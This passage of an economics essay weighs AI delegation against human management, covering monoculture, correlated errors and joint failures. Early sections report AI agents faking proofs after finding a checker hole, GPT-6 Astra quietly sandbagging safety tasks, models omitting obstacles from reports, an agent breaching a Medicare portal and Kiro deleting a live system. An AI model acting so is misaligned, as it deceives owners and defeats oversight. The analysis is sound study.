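In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task involved a test that no honest agent could pass. A case at Google DeepMind shows that agents can also start cheating on their own. The technology site tbreak reports that researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the proof checker, and fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints, so an owner who read them would have learned of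 the fraud with almost no effort.

A team of agents that shares its files could therefore ruin a lot of work at once. But owners can respond without hiring a human manager. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and making sure warnings arrive before then. An owner could also choose a model that doesn't copy cheats. An owner who keeps human managers but uses AI programmers needs the same precautions, so this kind of cheating narrows the growth gap only where human managers would notice what the delegating owner's systems miss.

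### Work left undone

Withheld effort is harder to notice than a fake result. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did less than it could without telling the user. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI changed only the names, comments and documentation in the same programming tasks to make them look like either safety research or AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

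The gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points when researchers left out every run in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, so the model was probably not planning to harm OpenAI. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thinks the model may find such tasks "sketchy" but not want to refuse openly. If so, a debt collector or a casino might also get less work than it pays for, though OpenAI did not test work for ordinary businesses.

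An agent's motive hardly matters to its owner, because the work does not get done either way. One OpenAI researcher made no progress for days with Astra, then progressed quickly after switching to another model. Without a second model for comparison, an owner could easily conclude that the task was difficult.

### When checking stops paying

Whether an owner should check an agent's work depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a year and saves $2 on each, for a total of $20,000. If one decision in 1,000 is a mistake that costs $5,000, the ten mistakes cost $50,000, and the owner loses $30,000 by delegating without checks. If a person checks every decision at $1 each and catches 80% of the mistakes, the checks cost $10,000 and the two remaining mistakes cost another $10,000, so the owner breaks even.

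If the AI improves to one error in 10,000, unchecked delegation gains $15,000. Checking still costs $10,000 but now prevents only $4,000 of expected losses, so checked delegation gains $9,000. The owner does better by dropping the human checker, although the AI still makes mistakes. The two options break even at one error in 4,000, where each check prevents $1 of expected loss and costs $1.

A cheaper checker changes the result. The last column below assumes an AI that checks each decision for five cents and also catches 80% of mistakes.

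| Error rate | No checks | Human checker | AI checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −$30,000 | $0 | $9,500 |
| 1 in 4,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $17,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 | $18,500 |

The AI checker does better than the human in every row. Even at the highest error rate, it would need to catch only 61% of the mistakes to match the human. It might catch fewer if it shares the first agent's blind spots. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it checked and still rejected nearly every cheat, but it had a clear rule to apply. The AI "CEO" of Anthropic's vending business had to use its judgement and was often too lenient. AI checkers may therefore be good at enforcing explicit rules but much worse at judging whether a decision is wise.

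Large decisions are different because a check costs little compared with what is at stake. If an expansion plan has a one in 1,000 chance of losing $5 million, a review that catches 80% of such mistakes is worth up to $4,000, enough to pay for several hours of a director's time. If the chance is one in 10,000, the review is still worth up to $400. Human review could therefore remain profitable for strategy long after it has stopped being profitable for routine orders. The 80% catch rate is the weak assumption, since a person may be no better than the AI at recognising a bad strategy, and may also block good ones.

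### The losses that human managers cause

In the example so far, the person the AI replaces never makes the $5,000 mistake. If that person also made it once in 1,000 decisions, the AI's mistakes would add no extra loss, and the owner would gain the full $20,000 from unchecked delegation. If the person made it once in 2,000 decisions, those mistakes would already cost the owner $25,000 a year. The AI would then add another $25,000 in mistakes and save $20,000, for a net loss of $5,000 instead of $30,000.

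Businesses run by people also lose money to fraud. Fraud investigators surveyed for *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, estimated that organisations lose 5% of their revenue each year to fraud by their own people. In a business whose yearly revenue equals its capital, that would lower annual growth by about five percentage points. The figure is an informed guess, and it includes theft by junior staff, whom an owner could replace with AI while still leaving business decisions to people. It excludes losses from laziness, vanity projects and honest mistakes. The median fraud by an owner or executive cost about $500,000, against $60,000 for an ordinary employee, so most of the danger comes with authority. An AI that controls a whole business would have at least as much authority as any executive.

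No one seems to have measured the same losses for AI managers, but OpenAI's data give a rough idea of how often an agent withholds effort on purpose. IT之家 reports that in everyday use of Astra by OpenAI staff, the model's reasoning included a decision to help less without telling the user in 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks. The second figure is about one in 900, close to the higher error rate in the example, though a task that an agent quietly cuts short will seldom cost $5,000.

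The comparison also depends on who manages the business now. The sole owner in Jensen and Meckling's account has no reason to cheat the business, so a disloyal AI would add a new cost. Shareholders of a large company already bear the cost of disloyal executives, so an AI would only have to be less disloyal than those executives to be an improvement. The risk of disloyal AI is therefore a stronger reason for a corner shop to keep human management than for a listed company to do so.

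### A breach that cost the owner little

Some misconduct by agents has little effect on the owner's finances. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated data and no patient histories. The government heard about the breach only in September, and set up a task force to investigate it and check the security of its networks.

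Australian taxpayers paid for that work. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the police opened no investigation and OpenAI will probably face no consequences. The company had to conduct its own review and received some bad publicity, but others bore the rest of the cost. An owner might prefer an agent that gets round obstacles, because it finishes more tasks. That could change if governments make firms pay for harm to others. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

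### Whether vendors would compete on loyalty

Owners can switch models quickly, which should give vendors a reason to sell loyal agents, and there are signs that it does. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond it 48% of the time. It also cancelled the release of a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that this model was worse at staying within users' limits and at explaining what it had done.

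Progress has been uneven, however. OpenAI's safety report on the models it did release in November, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An owner also cannot simply pick a trustworthy brand. Claude Opus 5.5 copied no cheats in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied them far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

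Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model when selection favours AI that serves humans. Copies of a model can put all their resources into multiplying, or give up a fraction c of them to help people. Humans reward the copies they believe to be helpful, and judge correctly with probability s. The reward B is a fraction of what a copy normally earns. Because some rewards go to unhelpful copies by mistake, helpfulness pays for itself in normal times only if:

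(2s − 1) × B ≥ c.

For vendors, c would be what a vendor gives up to make an agent loyal, and B would be the extra business that buyers give to agents they think are loyal. If loyalty costs 10% of earnings and buyers judge it correctly 80% of the time, the reward must be at least 17% of earnings. If buyers are right only 55% of the time, it must be at least 100%, and if they are guessing, no reward is large enough.

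In the model, helping humans can also insure AI copies against shared failures. Copies share weights and infrastructure, so they sometimes fail together, and humans can choose which ones to restore. Suppose such a failure occurs in 2% of training cycles, helping puts a copy at a 10% disadvantage, and people judge perfectly but offer no other reward. Selection then favours a mix in which copies help 20% of the time. If the AI can restore itself even a fifth as well as humans can restore it, the favoured share falls to zero. Vendors might face a similar threat from a scandal after which customers decide whom to trust again. The threat would be weaker for a vendor with enough other income to recover without those customers.

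Punishment can also fail by being too weak or too harsh. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, complying reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to comply reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge one case in ten. A penalty below about 12% is too weak to make compliance worthwhile. Above about 56%, pretending is the better strategy, because pretenders escape punishment while honest agents are sometimes punished by mistake. Better evaluation would widen the range of penalties that work. But it costs money, and in the model people who don't pay for it can share the benefits, so too few may pay. A business that tests its agents carefully may likewise improve the market for competitors who test nothing.

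Lo and Zhao leave out the companies that build and deploy AI, so their numbers don't predict what those companies will do. The helpful AI they describe also benefits humans in general, while a buyer wants an agent that benefits the buyer. Competition could therefore produce agents that never cheat their owners but readily fix prices for them.

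## Firms that hire with the same algorithm

Even a loyal and accurate AI can disappoint its owner if every rival uses it too. When two firms rank job applicants with the same software, both want the same person first, and both overlook any good applicant the software underrates. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. It tends to produce *correlated errors*, where different decision-makers make mistakes on the same cases or at the same time.

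Much of the research concerns hiring, where many employers already share software. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. This clearly harms those applicants, but the competitive argument depends on whether employers are harmed too, and whether an employer who keeps independent human judgement does better than the rest.

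### Two firms and one pool of applicants

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm open to both firms. Human evaluators have accuracy θ_H and the algorithm has accuracy θ_A, where a higher θ makes a ranking close to the true order more likely. The two human rankings are independent, but firms that use the algorithm receive the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

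The Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, makes the probabilities easy to calculate. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking φ times less likely, where φ = 1 + θ. Suppose the candidates, from best to worst, are Ana, Ben and Carla, and φ is 2 for human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm.

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Human evaluator | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
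| Ana, Ben, Carla | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Ana, Carla, Ben | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Carla, Ana | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

A human evaluator ranks Ana first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 60.2%. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that Ana would be worth a lot to either firm and the other two candidates would be worth nothing, so each firm just wants the best chance of hiring her.

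If both firms rely on people, the firm that picks first hires Ana 57.1% of the time, Ben 28.6% and Carla 14.3%. If the first firm hires Ben, the second hires Ana if its own evaluator ranks her above Carla, which happens 76.2% of the time. If the first firm hires Carla, the second hires Ana 66.7% of the time. The second firm therefore gets Ana 31.3% of the time overall. Since each firm is equally likely to go first, each has a 44.2% chance of hiring her.

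If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on a single list. They miss Ana only when she is last, which happens 12.4% of the time, so each firm's chance is 43.8%. The same method gives the mixed cases:

| A firm's chance of hiring Ana | Rival relies on people | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm relies on people | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

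A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each has a 43.8% chance of hiring Ana, compared with 44.2% if both had used human evaluators. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but sharing its list leaves Ana with one chance to be noticed instead of two.

With human accuracy unchanged, this trap exists when the algorithm puts Ana first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, both firms gain from adopting it. If it is less accurate, but still better than the human evaluators, only one firm adopts it. The other does better by staying independent, which is true only when the algorithm's advantage over the human evaluators is less than about two percentage points.

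Even then, the independent firm falls behind its rival. If the algorithm puts Ana first 58.7% of the time, a firm that keeps its human evaluator has a 43.7% chance of hiring her and would have 43.3% if it switched, so it is right to keep the evaluator. But its rival, which uses the algorithm, has a 45.3% chance. Selection depends on the growth gap between the two firms, so it still favours the algorithm. Once both firms have adopted it, they suffer the joint loss equally, so neither falls behind the other.

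The two firms together would often do best if one used the algorithm and the other kept its human evaluators. With the accuracies in the table, the chance that one of them hires Ana is 89.4% with this mix, 88.4% if both use human evaluators, and 87.6% if both use the algorithm. The mix remains best for the pair until the algorithm ranks Ana first about 69% of the time. But the firm that kept its human evaluators would do better by switching to the algorithm, and nothing in the model compensates it for not switching.

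Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some better algorithm creates this trap. Their proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about first place, each list's top candidate must on average be better than the second candidate on that list. A firm that picks second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models don't. In the Plackett-Luce model, sharing an algorithm has no effect. In another model, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's algorithm than by using an equally accurate evaluator of its own.

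The losses in the paper's examples are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires. In another with three firms, each firm's payoff falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The model does not include the cost of the rankings. If the algorithm is cheaper than a human evaluator, firms will adopt it even when it is slightly less accurate, and the joint loss could be larger.

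### Larger markets

With many employers, the joint loss can be much greater. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) studies a market in which each firm sees an applicant's true value plus random error. Applicants can take a job at any firm whose estimate of them is above its hiring cutoff. When 100 firms judge independently, almost every applicant gets an estimate that is well above their true value from at least one firm, and the largest overestimate is about the same for everyone. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an applicant's highest estimate is about 2.5 too high, give or take 0.4. The cutoff rises to offset this, so true value largely determines who gets a job.

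When all firms use the same algorithm, each applicant gets only one estimate, and if it is too low, every firm rejects them. Firms that judge applicants independently can therefore hire better people as a group, even if each firm is much less accurate than the algorithm. This holds only if extreme errors are rare. When they are common, the most overestimated applicants get the jobs regardless of their ability.

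On average, applicants prefer the shared algorithm. The same number of people get jobs either way, but applicants the algorithm rates highly get offers from every firm and can choose their favourite.

Peng and Garg compare a market where every firm uses the same algorithm with one where no firms share an algorithm. An owner deciding whether to keep human recruiters needs to know how one independent firm would do among many that share an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan partly answer this with a simulation of five firms that choose from six candidates in a fixed order. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than people, the first firm uses it and the other four do better with their own evaluators, but all five use it when it is much more accurate. Most firms in a market can therefore benefit from independence, but again only if they give up little accuracy.

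*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm chooses its ranking method selfishly, the firms together still hire at least half the value they could have hired under the best combination of methods. This holds for any number of firms and methods, provided that every method is more likely to rank a better candidate above a worse one than the reverse. The authors find the result reassuring, although losing half the value would be a disaster for most businesses.

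The guarantee weakens if the rankings are biased. If δ measures how far a method can favour the wrong candidate, with zero meaning no such bias, the best possible total is at most 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times what the firms achieve. This limit is 2 when δ is 0, about 2.6 when δ is 0.2, and 5 when δ is 0.5.

The worst case in the proof has two algorithms and no human evaluators. Among a huge number of worthless candidates, there is one excellent candidate and one who is nearly as good. One shared algorithm always ranks the best candidate first but ranks everyone else at random. The other places both good candidates near the top, high enough that the firms will hire both. Every firm chooses the first algorithm because it gives them a chance of hiring the best candidate, and the one who is nearly as good almost certainly goes unhired. The firms would avoid this loss if they used the other algorithm,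 so even a very large loss from monoculture need not be a reason to have people evaluate candidates.

### When rivals gain by being different

Firms that sell products can have a stronger reason to avoid each other's choices. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models producers who use an AI tool to create content and earn less when others create the same thing. In its simplest example, two producers can each make a popular product worth 3 or a niche one worth 2, and they split the value if they choose the same product. If both always make the popular one, each earns 1.5. In equilibrium, each makes it 80% of the time and earns 1.8 on average. Each would earn 1.9 on average if both made it 60% of the time, but either could then gain by making it more often. Competition therefore leads producers to differ, though less than would be best for them as a group.

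Raghavan tested the theory with *Scattergories*, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. An answer was worth less when several players gave it. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, gave a valid answer 92% of the time when playing alone, against 68% for Microsoft's Phi 3.5. With more players, Phi 3.5 scored higher than Llama 3.1 because its valid answers were more varied. A firm in a crowded market would therefore have chosen the wrong model if it had considered only accuracy.

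The producers in this model all use AI, and they can stand out by picking a different tool. Switching to another AI model changed the answers much more than rewording the prompt did. Raghavan expects this competition to encourage developers to make their AI models different from one another. If he is right, competition would reduce monoculture without giving any advantage to businesses run by people.

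### When rivals gain by making the same mistakes

In pricing, firms can profit from correlated errors. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell identical goods. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict whether a customer would pay full price or needs a discount. If only one firm offers a discount, most customers choose that firm. Firms whose algorithms make the same predictions never undercut each other, so they can charge full price with less risk of losing the customer.

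Suppose two firms compete for customers, three quarters of whom would pay full price. A firm makes a profit of 3 on a full-price sale and 1 on a discounted sale. When the firms' prices differ, 10% of the customers who could pay full price still buy at the higher price. If the firms use separate algorithms that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, each firm earns 0.89 per customer. If they share an algorithm that is right only 60% of the time, each earns 0.90. If one firm then switched to its own algorithm that is right 70% of the time, its profit would fall to 0.82 despite the greater accuracy, because the two firms would start undercutting each other.

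Jo and colleagues prove that customers are always worse off when the algorithms' errors are more correlated, as long as both firms follow their algorithms. The more readily customers switch to the cheaper seller, the more the firms gain from correlated errors. If customers hardly compare prices, firms prefer independent algorithms, because being undercut costs them little. In a test with Californian census data, two simulated firms sometimes earned more when both used a simple, less accurate prediction method than when both used a better one whose errors were less alike.

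Harrington (2024) points out that a company selling pricing software to several competitors has a reason to design it to soften competition, because the company can charge more and sell more when its customers earn higher profits. A firm run by people could buy the same software, so the extra profit does not depend on full delegation, though owners who insist on setting prices themselves would forgo it.

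Competition law could take away some of the profit from using the same algorithm as a rival. Agreements to fix prices are illegal in the United States, but rivals who separately choose the same software because it works best are unlikely to break the law. Jo and colleagues argue that courts should treat deliberately choosing an algorithm that matches a rival's as possible collusion, particularly if a more accurate one was available. Such a rule would make it riskier to set prices with shared software, but it would not require a human to set any price.

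### How alike AI models are

These theories mostly contrast a shared algorithm with independent judgement. Firms that buy from different AI developers fall in between, and several studies have measured where. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

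Models from the same company were somewhat more alike. More accurate models were also more alike, even when their companies and designs differed. But chance is a low standard of comparison. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so people who got the same questions wrong might also have agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 models rated real résumés. If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only about 0.3% of people would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Of the options that used AI, sharing one randomly chosen model gave employers the worst hires. Employers did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, but their accuracy more than made up for the reduced variety.

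Measurements on newer models support the same conclusion. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among 15 models from nine providers, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On a mix of tasks, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, it was 0.40 and 0.38, so using a model from a different provider barely reduced the correlation.

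Chen then gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. An owner who checks only how often two models fail together could underestimate how often all the available models fail together. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few of them.

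Asking several models and taking a vote does not always help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on each of 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one to trust.

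Some pairs of models do differ a lot. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as for two versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and an open-weight model was only 0.07. An owner who wants a different opinion could therefore consult a less prominent AI, though it would probably be less accurate.

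A fact-checking experiment also found that brand is a poor guide to whether two models make different mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the main judge than one from the same family. Results improved most when the checker and the judge made different mistakes, which could happen even when both came from the same family. Owners would have to test models on their own decisions to find a combination that helps.

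### Whether a person adds more than a second AI

People seem to share fewer of an AI's mistakes than another leading AI does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Gemini and groups of three people on questions about AI safety. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, against 0.41 for a model and a human group. Someone who always chose the better of two answers would have been right about 78% or 79% of the time with a model and a human group, but 75% of the time with the two models. On their own, the human groups were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%, so the groups' errors were more independent without being much more frequent.

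The gap was wider when people and AI systems tried to spot fake images presented as legal evidence. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of four AI systems, and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one system. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models from different companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If employers' evaluators resemble forecasters, firms that each rely on their own people would be much closer to the independent judgement in the hiring models than firms that each buy a different AI.

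People's judgements are not fully independent of AI's, however. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasting errors also tend to go in the same direction, and the correlation was quite strong in one of its data sets. The researchers tried prompting the AI to correct human errors, argue against the usual view or use different information, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative. Recruiters who ask the same chatbot for advice would probably make more similar judgements too, so an owner who pays people for independent judgement would have to make sure they form their own opinion before asking it.

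The value of that opinion depends on how accurate the AI already is. Suppose an AI makes the right yes-or-no decision 95% of the time. A person is right in half of the cases that the AI gets wrong, but wrong in 30% of the cases that it gets right. They will disagree on 31% of decisions, and the person will be right in only about 8% of those disagreements. An owner who always sided with the person would be right 69% of the time. To benefit from the disagreements, the owner needs a way to find out who is right, such as a trial period for a job applicant or a small test of a new product.

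That further check costs money, and in this example more than nine in ten disagreements would be false alarms. Like other human checks, it is more likely to be worth its cost for a senior appointment than for routine hiring. In routine hiring, a firm would probably do better to follow the AI and accept the mistakes it shares with its rivals.

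## When many firms fail together: quantitative funds in 2007 and the CrowdStrike outage in 2024

Using the same AI as rivals does not in itself make a business riskier for its owner. If an AI manager ruins one year in twenty, the owner loses the same amount whether or not rivals do badly in the same year. Failing together can even reduce the loss, because customers can't switch to a rival. In the hiring model, sharing an algorithm did harm only because the firms wanted the same people.

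Joint failure affects an individual owner in two main ways. It can move prices, so that each firm's losses worsen the others'. It can also send customers to the firms that are still working, which then have an unusually good year. The first happened to hedge funds in August 2007 and the second to airlines in July 2024. People ran these firms, but many of the firms relied on the same methods or software, as firms that delegate to the same AI would.

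### Similar funds in August 2007

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, studied hedge funds that picked shares with computer models. A typical fund bought shares it expected to do well and bet the same amount against shares it expected to do badly, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly have affected it. In the week of 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds suffered unprecedented losses. The financial press reported that they had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. The stock market moved little on the Tuesday and Wednesday, when these funds lost heavily, and other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses.

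Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when a firm with a large portfolio of this kind had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because it had lost money on credit investments as the US mortgage market deteriorated. It sold the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and bought back the shares it had bet against, which raised theirs. Funds with similar models held the same positions and lost on both sides. Many then cut their positions to limit their losses, which meant making the same trades and pushing prices further. The funds whose portfolios overlapped most with the first seller's lost the most.

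The models probably still worked. But as competition reduced the profit on each trade, the funds had borrowed more to keep up their returns, so a small move in prices caused a large loss.

On Friday, prices regained much of the lost ground. Suppose a fund worth $100 million had lost $20 million by Thursday night, and its original positions then regained $15 million. The fund would end the week with $95 million if it had kept them all, but with $87.5 million if it had sold half on Thursday.

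In a follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced two bursts of forced selling, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and the other from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally make money by buying what others are keen to sell also pulled back. A simulation of these traders' strategy lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after.

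Owners with cash or little debt do best in such a week. Shortly before the August week, the investment firm Citadel had bought the portfolio of Sowood, a fund that had lost more than half its value in July. It is less clear who bought during that week, because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records and called their whole account tentative. Funds run by human stock pickers seem to have escaped the worst because they owned different shares. An AI that avoided popular positions or borrowed less would have had the same protection. Human managers were not reliably calm, since Khandani and Lo describe a climate of fear and panic that made managers quicker to cut risk.

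### Airlines with and without CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. Airlines had trouble checking in passengers and calculating the weight and balance of aircraft. Fortune (2024) reported that Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike and cancelled relatively few flights. By 2:30 that afternoon, Delta had cancelled 16% of its flights for the day, United 9%, American 6% and Southwest almost none (Skift, 2024).

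The faulty software explains only part of what followed. Webster (2024) reported that Delta returned to normal four full days after most other large airlines had nearly recovered. Delta cancelled over 7,000 flights, affecting 1.3 million passengers, according to *2024 Delta Air Lines disruption*. Aviation News Online puts the expected loss of revenue at $380 million. Fortune reported that when Delta complained, Microsoft and CrowdStrike replied that its competitors relied more heavily on their products and had not suffered in the same way. If that is true, Delta's main problem was its slow recovery. By Monday it was almost the only airline still failing, so its passengers could turn to others.

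The outage barely affected JetBlue, which gained some of the passengers from other airlines' cancelled flights. JetBlue (2024) told investors that these passengers had raised its revenue, as had stronger bookings in Latin America and its own plan to increase revenue. Its shares rose by nearly 10%, according to Quartz. A Citi analyst quoted by Fortune thought part of the improvement might be temporary, which seems likely because a stranded traveller who buys one ticket may not become a regular customer.

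Southwest and Alaska had little room to benefit from the outage because it happened during the summer holiday season, when, as Fortune noted, they had few seats left. An airline could keep more seats empty in case a rival fails, but it would lose money on them the rest of the time. Southwest had also cancelled almost 17,000 flights after a winter storm in 2022, so a customer who wanted to avoid another breakdown had no obvious reason to prefer it to Delta.

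Southwest avoided the outage because it used different security software, and an owner who delegates everything to AI can also choose a different supplier. In some places, people served as a backup by doing the work by hand. According to Skift, one passenger in India received a handwritten boarding pass. A business without staff who can do this would not have that backup.

### How many firms a windfall can support

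Suppose a firm that delegates all its decisions to AI earns 10 in a normal year. In one year in twenty, the AI fails at all such firms at once, and each loses 20. A delegating firm then earns an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 a year. A human-directed firm earns 8 every year, plus a windfall in the bad years, when it gains customers from the delegating firms. It matches their average if the windfall is 10, which adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 a year.

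The firms that are still working have to share what the delegators lose. If the total windfall is 100, it can give ten human-directed firms 10 each:

| Human-directed firms | Windfall for each | Their average profit | Delegators' average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 8.25 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

If only five firms in a market of 100 are human-directed, they earn more than the firms that delegate to AI, so others have a reason to copy them. Once there are twenty, some of them would earn more by delegating. The number therefore tends towards ten, so competition would keep about one firm in ten under human direction and leave the rest to AI.

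The protected group is somewhat larger if the figures are percentages of capital and firms reinvest all their profits, because a large loss does extra damage to compound growth. Each firm then needs a windfall of about 5.4, so a total of 100 can support about 18 firms. In practice, even a small group might struggle to survive, because its members would have to wait many years for the windfall and have spare capacity when it came, which Southwest and Alaska lacked.

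More reliable AI would shrink the group of human-directed firms. If the joint failure came only once in 40 years, delegators would average 9.25 and each human-directed firm would need a windfall of 50, so the same total windfall would support two of them. If the failure came more often than once in 15 years, human-directed firms would earn more on average than delegators even without a windfall.

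An owner who delegates to a different AI could do better than either group. If this AI also fails once in twenty years, but at a different time from the popular one, its owner averages 8.5 before any windfall and gains customers when the other delegators fail. Human-directed firms would keep their advantage only if the alternative AI tended to fail in the same years as the popular one. That is plausible because the errors of leading models are strongly correlated.

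### Amazon's outages

Teams inside one large company could also fail together if they all used the same AI. In November 2025, Amazon's leaders pushed employees to use Kiro, its AI coding tool, and wrote that they did not plan to support additional tools from other companies (Tangermann, *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*). They also set a target of 80% weekly use (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). Several outages followed, but Amazon and the press disagree about AI's part in them.

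The first was in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers had let the tool, Kiro, make changes without oversight, which caused a 13-hour outage. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and no rule required a colleague to review its changes. Amazon blames an employee's error in setting permissions. It says the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and that no customers enquired about it. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

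More serious outages hit Amazon's online shop in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. An early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages. Amazon says the incidents were unrelated and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The company says AI-written code caused none of the outages.

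Reports also conflict on whether Amazon then required more human sign-off for changes to the shop. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies this. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers needed two reviews before making a change. Amazon's denial and NDTV's account could both be true if the reviews applied to every change, with or without AI. Amazon has confirmed only the review rule at AWS.

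None of these accounts shows that relying on one tool caused the outages. In the wiki incident, a person passed on the AI's mistake, so adding a human does not guarantee a useful check. Amazon also kept using AI for coding, and in May 2026 it gave in to employees who wanted Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. But it chose to have people check changes to live systems, even though it had announced about 30,000 office job cuts between October and January.

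### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

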